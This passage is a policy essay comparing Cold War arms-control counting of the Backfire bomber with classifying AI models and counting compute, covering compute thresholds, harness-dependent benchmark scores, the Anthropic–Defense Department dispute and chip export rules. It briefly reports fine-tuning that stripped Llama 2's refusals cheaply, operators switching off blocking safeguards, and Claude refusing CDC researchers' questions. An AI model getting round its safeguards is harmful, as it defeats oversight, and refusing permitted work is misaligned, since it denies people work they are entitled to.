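The words "functionally related" matter because a coat of paint is visible but does not stop an aircraft from dropping bombs, whereas removing the bomb bay does. SALT II relaxed this requirement for heavy bombers without long-range cruise missiles. Since they already counted in the aggregate, any external difference was enough to exempt them from the lower ceiling of 1,320. The US Air Force later put curved fairings at the wing roots of the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, mainly so that satellites could identify them.

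The Backfire had no feature that revealed its intended targets as clearly as a bomb bay reveals that an aircraft is a bomber. It needed bombs, engines and fuel tanks whether it was bound for New York or Hamburg. The refuelling probe came closest to a functional difference, but mechanics could reinstall a removed probe, and a Backfire without one could still reach some American cities on a one-way flight.

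**The parties can count every object of a type alike** if satellites cannot tell which ones are dangerous. SALT II treated every ICBM launcher in two Ukrainian missile fields, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as a launcher for missiles with multiple warheads. Some of the silos held single-warhead missiles but looked too much like the others to be counted separately. The Soviet Union was able to accept this overcount because it was limited to two missile fields and affected only a ceiling below the aggregate. The same rule would have counted every naval Backfire against the aggregate itself.

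Fractional counting treats a dual-role weapon as part of a strategic weapon instead of counting it fully or not at all. The Senate amendment, for example, would have counted a Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic weapon and an FB-111 as half of one. The next table applies these fractions to 400 Backfires, the number the House panel expected by 1985, and 75 FB-111s. The other weapons in the table are those that each country declared in November 1978.

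| Rule | Soviet total | Soviet cut to reach 2,250 | US total | US cut to reach 2,250 | Soviet lead after the cuts, with uncounted aircraft included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both count as zero | 2,504 | 254 | 2,284 | 34 | 325 |
| Both count as one | 2,904 | 654 | 2,359 | 109 | 0 |
| Three-quarters and one-half | 2,804 | 554 | 2,321.5 | 71.5 | 62.5 |

The last column assumes that each country fills its ceiling and keeps all its Backfires or FB-111s. Under the fractions, the Soviet Union would have had 400 Backfires and room for 1,950 other weapons, or 2,350 in all. The United States would have had 75 FB-111s and room for 2,212.5 other weapons, or 2,287.5 in all. The amendment would have removed about four-fifths of the numerical lead that full exemption would have allowed. For Moscow it was still close to a full count, because Moscow would have had to cut 300 weapons beyond the 254 cuts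 already due.

Both fleet sizes are uncertain. The Soviet Union had only 235 Backfires in 1984. With that number, the fractions would have required a total cut of about 430. Croker gives 75 FB-111s in his text and 65 in his aircraft table, but the difference changes the American total by only five.

The harder problem is choosing the weights. Croker's table happens to give ratios close to the amendment's. A Backfire with a range of 5,000 nautical miles has 74 percent of the Bear's range, and the FB-111 has 51 percent of the B-52D's. Nothing shows that the senators reasoned this way, and other comparisons give quite different answers. At 3,700 nautical miles, the range that became known after the Cold War, the Backfire has only 55 percent of the Bear's range. Its bomb load is four-fifths of the Bear's and twice the Bison's. The CIA and the Air Force would have kept arguing, but about the fraction.

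Counting each Backfire as a fraction of a heavy bomber can also produce a larger error than leaving it out. Suppose a Backfire added one-fifth as much to the threat against the United States as a heavy bomber did. Then 400 Backfires were equivalent to 80 heavy bombers. Leaving them out would undercount the threat by 80 heavy bombers, while using the amendment's weight of three-quarters would overcount it by 220. That weight is more accurate than zero only if a Backfire was worth more than three-eighths of a heavy bomber, and many American officials would have put it lower.

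Governments can still agree on artificial weights when both gain. SALT II provided that a bomber equipped only for air-to-surface ballistic missiles would count as the number of missiles it could carry, although neither side had any. START counted a heavy bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles as a single warhead, however many bombs it could carry. This rule deliberately undercounted bombers' weapons because bombers are slower than missiles and less useful for a surprise attack.

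**Separate ceilings.** If each class of weapon has its own ceiling, negotiators don't have to agree on how much of one class equals a given amount of the other. According to *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, an account on the security-policy website New Paradigms Forum, Britain and the United States could not agree on naval limits until they settled the wording on cruiser classes in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The treaty divided cruisers by gun size, at 6.1 inches. The United States got 180,000 tons of the heavier-gunned class and 143,500 tons of the lighter, while Britain got 146,800 and 192,200. Each country got the larger allowance in the class it wanted, and their totals were within five percent of each other.

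But a ship could change class after it was built. Japan built four large cruisers of the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, so that they counted as light. It designed them to take heavier turrets, and after the treaty had lapsed it gave them eight-inch guns. Anyone who counted those ships in 1935 would have classified them correctly but underestimated how powerful they could become.

American officials repeatedly proposed a separate ceiling for the Backfire. Croker reports that in May 1977 they offered to put the bomber and the cruise missile together in a three-year protocol, and that Gromyko refused. Croker suggested that the next round of talks should take the grey-area weapons in three groups: aircraft, land-based missiles and sea-based systems. The aircraft group would have included the Backfire, the F-111 and some British and French bombers. In 1987 the superpowers reached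 a separate agreement on intermediate-range land-based missiles, but they dealt with the aircraft only as part of the much larger count of conventional forces.

Side assurances can cover conduct that counting cannot, such as where an aircraft is based or how its crews train. American officials drew up twelve assurances for the Backfire, which Vance reportedly found so ridiculous that he left them to a deputy. In July 1977 Warnke told the House Armed Services Committee that a protocol would keep the bomber out of the Arctic and away from tankers. In April 1978 Vance asked in Moscow for a ban on forward basing and for restrictions on training. Gromyko rejected parts of the request, and Brezhnev's statement included neither the ban nor the restrictions. In 1985 the Reagan administration complained about Arctic airfields, whose use its predecessor had tried and failed to prohibit.

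The main weakness of an assurance is that the side giving it chooses what to leave out, and tends to leave out whatever it might want to do. Negotiating an assurance also takes time. In a later article that Croker quotes, Bertram thought that much of the American effort after Vladivostok had gone into protecting the treaty from critics at home, and doubted that the mostly marginal improvements were worth the delay.

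### Where category counting works

Counting works for single-purpose objects such as silos, and it can also work for a weapon with several roles if the agreement covers all of them. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe counted combat aircraft regardless of whether they would attack tanks, airfields or bridges, because it was meant to limit aircraft in all three roles.

Thresholds work when few cases lie near them. START's range limit of 8,000 kilometres fell in a wide gap between the range of the Backfire and that of the shortest-ranged bomber on the SALT II list, which could fly more than 11,000 kilometres. A modest measurement error or upgrade would not have moved any of these aircraft across the limit.

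## Can a general-purpose AI model be classed as civilian or military?

Nobody can tell whether a general-purpose AI model is civilian or military by examining it, because the model can do many tasks and customers can build it into many products. The same model might write advertisements for a shop and summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. The American company Anthropic sells Claude to businesses and the public. US defence and intelligence agencies have also used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

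Vaynman and Volpe compare AI with other weapons technologies when they place it in their "dead zone". They do not draw the narrower parallels between AI models and the Backfire, which are untested analogies.

### The old tests applied to a model

If models are classed by capability, almost every leading model is military. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. The test is too broad. Counting one-way flights with tankers would have had the same problem, because it would have classed the FB-111 as a strategic bomber.

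A test based on design is too narrow, because developers build these models for general use. Developers do build some versions for military customers. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security users. But government offices also use the ordinary product. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using commercial Claude. If a military office used an ordinary subscription, this test would miss it.

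Deployment is more informative, but only to those who can see it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, first to a limited group of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users and through other companies' cloud services. The seller may know which customers are armed forces, but a foreign government does not, and it has no evidence comparable to a photograph of bombers parked near Murmansk.

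The Soviet definition of 1969 was based on geography, which matters much less for software that people can use over a network. The potential for upgrades matters more, because a user can change what a model does by giving it new tools, training it further or removing its restrictions.

### What the laws count

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these questions by counting the arithmetic that goes into training. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as the model processes tokens, which are short pieces of text. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is:

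C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

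The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which include those with high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition is nearly as circular as SALT II's "similar or superior" clause for future bombers. Unlike the SALT II clause, the Act also sets a numerical threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

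California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. Llama 3.1's training compute is therefore almost four times the European threshold and well under half the one in the two state laws.

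The compute used to train a model is roughly comparable to the Backfire's fuel load. It is a large, measurable input to the model's ability, but better training data or methods can also produce a more able model with the same compute. One advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can predict before training whether a model will cross it.

The European law excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a system on sale for both civilian and military purposes remains covered. The negotiators of SALT II made the opposite choice when they left a dual-role bomber out of the treaty. The European choice places little burden on armed forces, because their exclusively military systems are still excluded. California's law makes no exception for models with military customers, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the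 federal government's lawful activity.

Some developers also set their own capability levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for models that could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a "Critical" level for models that could open new ones. These levels measure danger more directly than compute does. But OpenAI writes the definitions, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has reached a level. The arrangement is similar to letting Tupolev, the bureau that designed the Backfire, decide whether the bomber counted as strategic.

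### One model, two scores

Any rule based on measured capability has to specify the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 tests machine reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the model has to work out. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in the other.

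The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and manages what the model retains. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The better result cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

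The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. If a law had restricted models scoring above 80 percent, Astra would have been over the limit in the adapter and under it in the Standard harness, although neither score was a mistake. A training-compute threshold would not have captured this difference, because both scores came from the same trained model.

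This resembles the way a bomber's range depends on its flight profile, and it led to the same mistake of comparing figures obtained under different conditions. News reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web, which admits making the comparison itself, Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, rather than the almost thirteen times implied by the reported figures.

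A harness may be more like a tanker than a flight profile, since it is equipment outside the model that extends what the model can do. Regulators could test every model in the same plain harness, much as START's range limit presumably ignored in-flight refuelling. The scores would be comparable, but they would understate what a well-equipped user could achieve, and armed forces are likely to be well equipped.

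### Is a safeguard like a missing refuelling probe?

Developers sometimes sell similar capabilities with different levels of restriction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 differ in their safeguards, and the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Regulators might hope to treat the restricted version as civilian, much as SALT II exempted some aircraft of types that otherwise counted toward its limits.

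The best public description of such safeguards comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which set out three layers on commercial Claude. First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Second, separate software detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Third, a usage policy lists what customers agree not to do. Claude Gov's second layer is weaker. It records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot block anything. The table compares the layers with features of the Backfire, and its times are rough estimates.

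| Safeguard | Who can see whether it is there | Time needed to reverse it | Nearest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inside the model | Anyone able to question the model, imperfectly | Hours or days for someone who holds the model's files | The aircraft's design |
| Software that detects and blocks misuse | The operator; users see only refusals | Minutes for the operator | A missing refuelling probe |
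| Usage policy | The parties to the contract | None, since a customer can simply break it | Brezhnev's statement |

Removing the second layer, like refitting the Backfire's missing probe, restores an ability that the underlying system already has. But a satellite could photograph a Backfire's nose, and mechanics needed time to fit a probe to each aircraft, whereas an operator can switch off blocking software for one customer by changing settings, without anyone outside noticing. An inspector could test whether the public version refuses forbidden requests, but that would not show whether a less restricted version was running on another server.

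SALT II required "functionally related observable differences", and few features of an AI model are both functionally related and observable. Blocking software is functionally related to the danger but hard to observe, while a product name such as Claude Gov is easy to observe but doesn't guarantee any particular function.

### Open weights and the upgrade problem

A model's weights are the file of parameters that training produces. Some developers publish them, and anyone with suitable computers can then run, copy and modify the model. The second layer of safeguards doesn't cover these copies, because they run on servers the developer doesn't control. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer will usually not know who is breaking it.

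The first layer is also easy to remove. Further training on a small set of examples, known as fine-tuning, can undo a model's training to refuse requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that they had removed refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat models this way, including the largest, for less than $200 on a single graphics processor. Developers have since changed their models and training, but anyone who holds the weights can keep trying different methods without the developer's knowledge.

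Compute thresholds are badly suited to detecting this kind of upgrade. By the same formula, fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3.1 on ten million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in the original training. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule sensibly exempts thousands of small firms that adapt models for customer service, but it also exempts someone who strips a model's safeguards.

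Most American agencies expected some warning before the Soviet Union gave the Backfire an intercontinental role, but somebody can fine-tune an AI model for military use with almost no warning. A cautious regulator would therefore have to judge an open-weight model before its release and assume that somebody will remove its safeguards. This would be harsh on developers whose safeguards work well on their own servers, but those safeguards do not apply when other people run the model on their own machines.

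### Promises by the user

A usage policy is a side assurance about a model, because it restricts what the customer does with the model without changing what the model can do. The Soviet Union made its promise about the Backfire to a rival, whereas the customer makes this one to the model's developer, which may be unable to check whether the customer keeps it.

The policy for the Defense Department's use of Claude was less restrictive than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see the Department's prompts, whereas the United States could at least watch the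 Backfire factory by satellite to check Brezhnev's promise on production.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive contracts. He warned that the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

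Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He said that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that where it was legal, the law had not caught up with AI. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough, and he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. More reliable models would therefore weaken his objection to autonomous weapons but not his objection to surveillance, which was to the purpose itself. A weapons restriction based largely on unreliability is unusual, because arms control normally limits systems because they work.

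On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The Department formalised the designation on 3 March under two statutes.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes some of the wording, which allows the Department to use its models "for all lawful purposes" within stated limits. The company says the agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, though this is a competitor describing its own contract. The agreement does offer something Anthropic's lacked: the models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software, and cleared OpenAI staff work alongside the government.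 OpenAI says this lets it check for itself that the Department is respecting the limits.

Some of the wording has weaknesses like those of Brezhnev's statement. Under a clause the parties added on 2 March, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. This limit does not cover accidental collection, and one of Anthropic's stated worries was that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended. The addition does cover commercially purchased personal data, which Amodei had pointed out as a gap in existing law. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Vance had sought a similar assurance about deployment for the Backfire's bases but failed to get it.

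The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department writes its own policy, but OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text supports this most clearly for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. But that directive sets conditions for such weapons rather than banning them, and the clause on human control gives no date. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that "all lawful purposes" leaves plenty of leeway.

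OpenAI also relies on the architecture, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is probably true of a drone that has to keep working when its radio link is jammed, but less obviously true of a weapon with a good connection to a server, so the contract's wording still matters.

If the Department breaks the terms, OpenAI can terminate the contract. Like withdrawal from SALT II, this is a poor remedy for a small breach. A company is unlikely to abandon a major customer over a few improper searches, even if its software detects them.

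### Two courts, two definitions

The dispute then raised another question of classification. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the first designation was unlawful. The designation was based on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for criticising its policy.

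On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person". As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, the majority held that this law does not require hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations. The majority saw the designation as a response to the company's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought that the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

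In the terms of the 1970s Backfire debate, the California court applied a test of intent and the appeals court a test of capability. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The evidence before the California court made that risk look smaller, because a deployed Claude model does not change and updating it means replacing it with a new one, which the Department tests before approving.

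The appeals court also relied on two past incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the CDC, and Anthropic had allegedly objected to a possible military operation. According to the California court, the refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, and nothing suggested malice or negligence. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to it.

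Thayer (2026) defends the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander has reason to worry about a system that may refuse an instruction during an operation, whether the refusal comes from malice or cautious training. But the Department could have met that concern by choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help it do. The concern does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

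The appeals court's reading complicates assurances about AI. If ordinary training, safeguards and contractual limits can count as manipulation, a supplier may be disqualified for the same features that reassure outsiders about its military model. OpenAI runs and updates its own safety software for the Department, which seems to give it more ongoing influence over the deployed system than Anthropic had. The Department accepted that arrangement, so developer control alone does not explain why it treated the two companies differently.

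On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. News reports to early December showed no decision. Meanwhile, an injunction blocks the first designation, but the Department can use the second to exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts.

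### Where the comparison breaks down

The Kazan plant took more than twenty years to build 497 Backfires, but anyone who holds a model's weights can make 497 copies in an afternoon for little more than the cost of storage. Limiting the number of copies would therefore achieve little. The European and American laws count each model once, however many people use it. Running many copies at once requires a lot of chips, so hardware may be easier to count.

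An AI model also has no airframe to photograph. But regulators can buy access to a public model and test it as often as they like, an advantage the CIA did not have with the Backfire in 1976. Outsiders may know less, however, about versions that a developer keeps for itself or supplies to a classified network than the CIA knew about the bomber.

Finally, private companies hold the leading American models. Brezhnev could make commitments for both the Soviet air force and the factory that supplied it. An American president who promised another country that Claude would not guide weapons would be making a promise about a company's product, and that company might be in court against his own government. The president could try to compel the company, but when Hegseth threatened to do that in February 2026, the aim was to remove restrictions.

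### Rules for uses or rules for models?

The same model can do harmless and harmful work, and a rule that names the harmful work does not restrict other uses. Anthropic's two restrictions worked this way, allowing the Defense Department to use Claude for intelligence analysis and even for cyberattacks. Another part of the European law likewise puts duties on AI systems for purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring, whatever model they contain. A rule about uses also does not become obsolete when a developer finds a more efficient way to train models.

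But classifying a model by its use requires someone to see that use. A bank's regulator can demand records of how the bank decides on loans, but nobody outside a classified network can demand records of how a model is used on it, and under Anthropic's contract even the supplier could not. Users can also change what they do with a model by typing a different request, far faster than an air force could move a squadron.

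The case for regulating capability is the Joint Chiefs' argument that intentions can change in a day. Tests or compute thresholds apply before anyone has misused the model, and they do not depend on the user's honesty. However, they also burden harmless users, as counting every Backfire would have burdened the Soviet navy. They are also only as reliable as the measurements behind them, and Astra's two scores show how open those measurements are to dispute.

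Whether to limit a model's use or its capability should depend largely on who runs it. If the developer runs it and can see what customers ask, the developer can enforce limits on use, and a strict limit on capability would prevent much useful work for little gain in safety. Once the weights are public, no one can enforce limits on use, so the last chance to regulate the model is before release, based on its capability. Classified deployments are the hardest case because the customer has good reasons to keep its prompts secret, yet a limit on use is credible only if the customer lets an outsider monitor how it uses the model. In OpenAI's contract, that outsider is OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in keeping the customer.

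## Can computing power shared by civilian and military users be counted?

Governments could probably count most of the large AI data centres in a country, but not the military share of the computing power inside them. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or a targeting model, and an operator can switch between the two by loading different software.

People who want to limit AI are drawn to computing power, or compute, because it depends on physical objects. Anyone can copy a model's weights, but chips must be made in a factory, and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the chips used to train large models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's advanced designs, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

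The buildings are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone. With servers and cooling, it needs roughly twice that, which is more than 100,000 American homes use.

The three common units for counting compute are the number of chips, the operations they can perform each second, and the total operations they perform over a period. American export rules use a rate called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but its TPP stays the same.

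### One data centre, two kinds of customer

The US armed forces rent much of their computing power from companies that also serve the public. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for AI work. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offered about three million military and civilian staff commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini.

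Some military computing runs on separate hardware. Amazon and Microsoft have isolated data centres for secret work, and an inspector could in principle count the chips in them. For less sensitive work, cloud companies often use encryption and access controls to keep military customers apart from others, so there may be no separate military hardware to inspect.

The Chinese government has promoted "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, as a national strategy since 2015. Researchers at Georgetown University examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that Chinese military bodies and state defence companies published in 2023 and 2024, and found many private firms and universities among the winners. Such notices name the supplier but usually don't show who owned the chips used for the work.

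Military purchases can also be small. In 2024 Reuters reported on tender documents showing that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with military ties, had bought six Nvidia A100 chips to train a model. Six chips would be too few to count under a treaty on large data centres.

### How much could a government divert?

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-class chips and truthfully declares 5 percent of them as military. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of the peak. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 H100s. The speed of the whole stock is then:

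100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that speed, the chips would complete 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, in about 29 days. The 5,000 military chips alone would need about 19 months. A treaty that counted only the declared military chips would therefore understate by a factor of 20 the computing power the government could divert, even though the declaration was accurate.

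This calculation assumes the government can take over every civilian chip and the operators can connect them all for one run. Chips must exchange results constantly during training, which requires fast links, so chips scattered among many small sites would be much less useful. If only half of the civilian chips could join, the run would take 55 days and the understatement would be about tenfold. Larger runs also have more breakdowns, so 40 percent may be too high for 100,000 chips.

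The work of running a trained model is easier to spread out than the work of training it, because each copy needs only a few chips. A government that wanted to analyse intercepted messages or search for software flaws could use almost all civilian chips without linking them together.

If an operator diverted 95,000 chips from paying customers to military use, the customers would complain within minutes. But a company that was already using most of the chips to train its own models could start a military run without any visible change outside the building.

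### Five possible counting rules

The table compares the main things a treaty could count. Counting more of what matters generally means revealing more to the other side.

| What the treaty counts | What it would miss | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| All chips above a set performance | Hidden chips, and large numbers of weaker ones | The size and location of a country's computing industry |
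| Declared military chips | Civilian chips the government could divert, and rented capacity | Which sites the armed forces depend on |
| Electrical power of data centres | Differences between chips, and whether the load is AI at all | Little that satellites and power companies do not already show |
| Total operations in each training run | The use of finished models, and military models too small to reach the limit | Records of what each developer trained, and when |
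| Type of work | Work that the operator has mislabelled | Code, data and perhaps the customers' requests |

Electrical power is the least intrusive thing to count, but it is only a loose measure of computing power. Nvidia's B200, which came out two years after the H100, performs about 60 percent more operations for each watt the chip draws. A country that replaced its H100s with B200s could gain about 60 percent more computing power while staying within a limit on megawatts.

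Counting declared military chips leaves out 95 percent of the compute in the example, yet it shows the other side where military computing sites are. Counting all chips above a set performance avoids both problems, because nobody has to identify the military ones. But it has the same drawback that counting every naval Backfire would have had, because chips in hospitals, banks and film studios would use up places under a limit that governments had designed for military use.

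### Export controls as a test

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China, largely because of their military uses. In doing so, it has tested several of the rules in the table on real companies, though not through a treaty.

The first version of the US export controls restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of the links between chips, which was capped at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but had links of 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had designed the chip to fit the rule, much as navies in the 1920s built cruisers to fit the 10,000-ton limit. The Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test a year after the first version.

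In January 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the controls on some older chips. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips whose TPP is below 21,000 and whose memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Manufacturers cannot easily exploit this limit by designing a new chip just below it, because the rule covers only products that were on sale in the United States when it came out.

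An exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military purpose or for a military or military-intelligence user, and that no such user will get remote access. The Chinese buyer must describe how it screens its own customers. If it rents out computing capacity, it and its customers need BIS's approval to share model weights trained on the chips with anyone not disclosed in the application.

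An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory can measure a chip's speed and memory, but it can't test whether the Chinese army will use the chip. BIS depends largely on what the buyer tells the exporter about that, and American officials need Chinese cooperation to visit a data centre in China. The clause on weights also seems to leave a gap, because it applies only where the buyer or user rents out capacity. A company that trained a model on its own chips could publish the weights, and the army could download them.

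Another condition in the same rule limits quantity, so it would hold even if every buyer lied about what the chips were for. For each product, the total TPP shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. If Americans had bought a million H200s, Chinese buyers could have up to 500,000. That limit is generous. At the rate in the example, 500,000 H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, could in theory complete 10²⁶ FLOP in six days.

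### Renting instead of buying

Controls on shipments did not clearly cover chips located abroad that a Chinese company used remotely. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as companies there built data centres to serve customers in China.

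Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its AI chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100s or H200s. Those chips would fill fewer than a hundred servers and, at 40 percent utilisation, take more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a leading model.

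The threshold depends on where the customer's parent company is and how much compute the customer gets, not on whether the customer is military. An outsider can check location and amount more easily than purpose. BIS has kept its older bans on military users, but for rented compute it has added a test that does not require identifying them. This is probably the clearest evidence from the export rules that a military label alone was not enough.

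The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence then, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). SALT II had no equivalent for a Backfire moved to the Arctic. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule is based on which company ultimately benefits, even if intermediaries are involved. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the regulators presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

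BIS's count can still miss chips spread across several sites, because it adds up compute only within a single site or across "linked" sites, which share work through a network. A customer that rented 700 chips at each of ten unlinked sites might stay below the threshold at all of them. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run thousands of copies of a finished one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider whether to separate the computers that serve restricted customers from their other computers, which shows that the count depends partly on how engineers arrange a network.

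The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos. These systems can run on the same chips as language models, so someone has to check that customers who claim the exemption are using the chips for recommendations.

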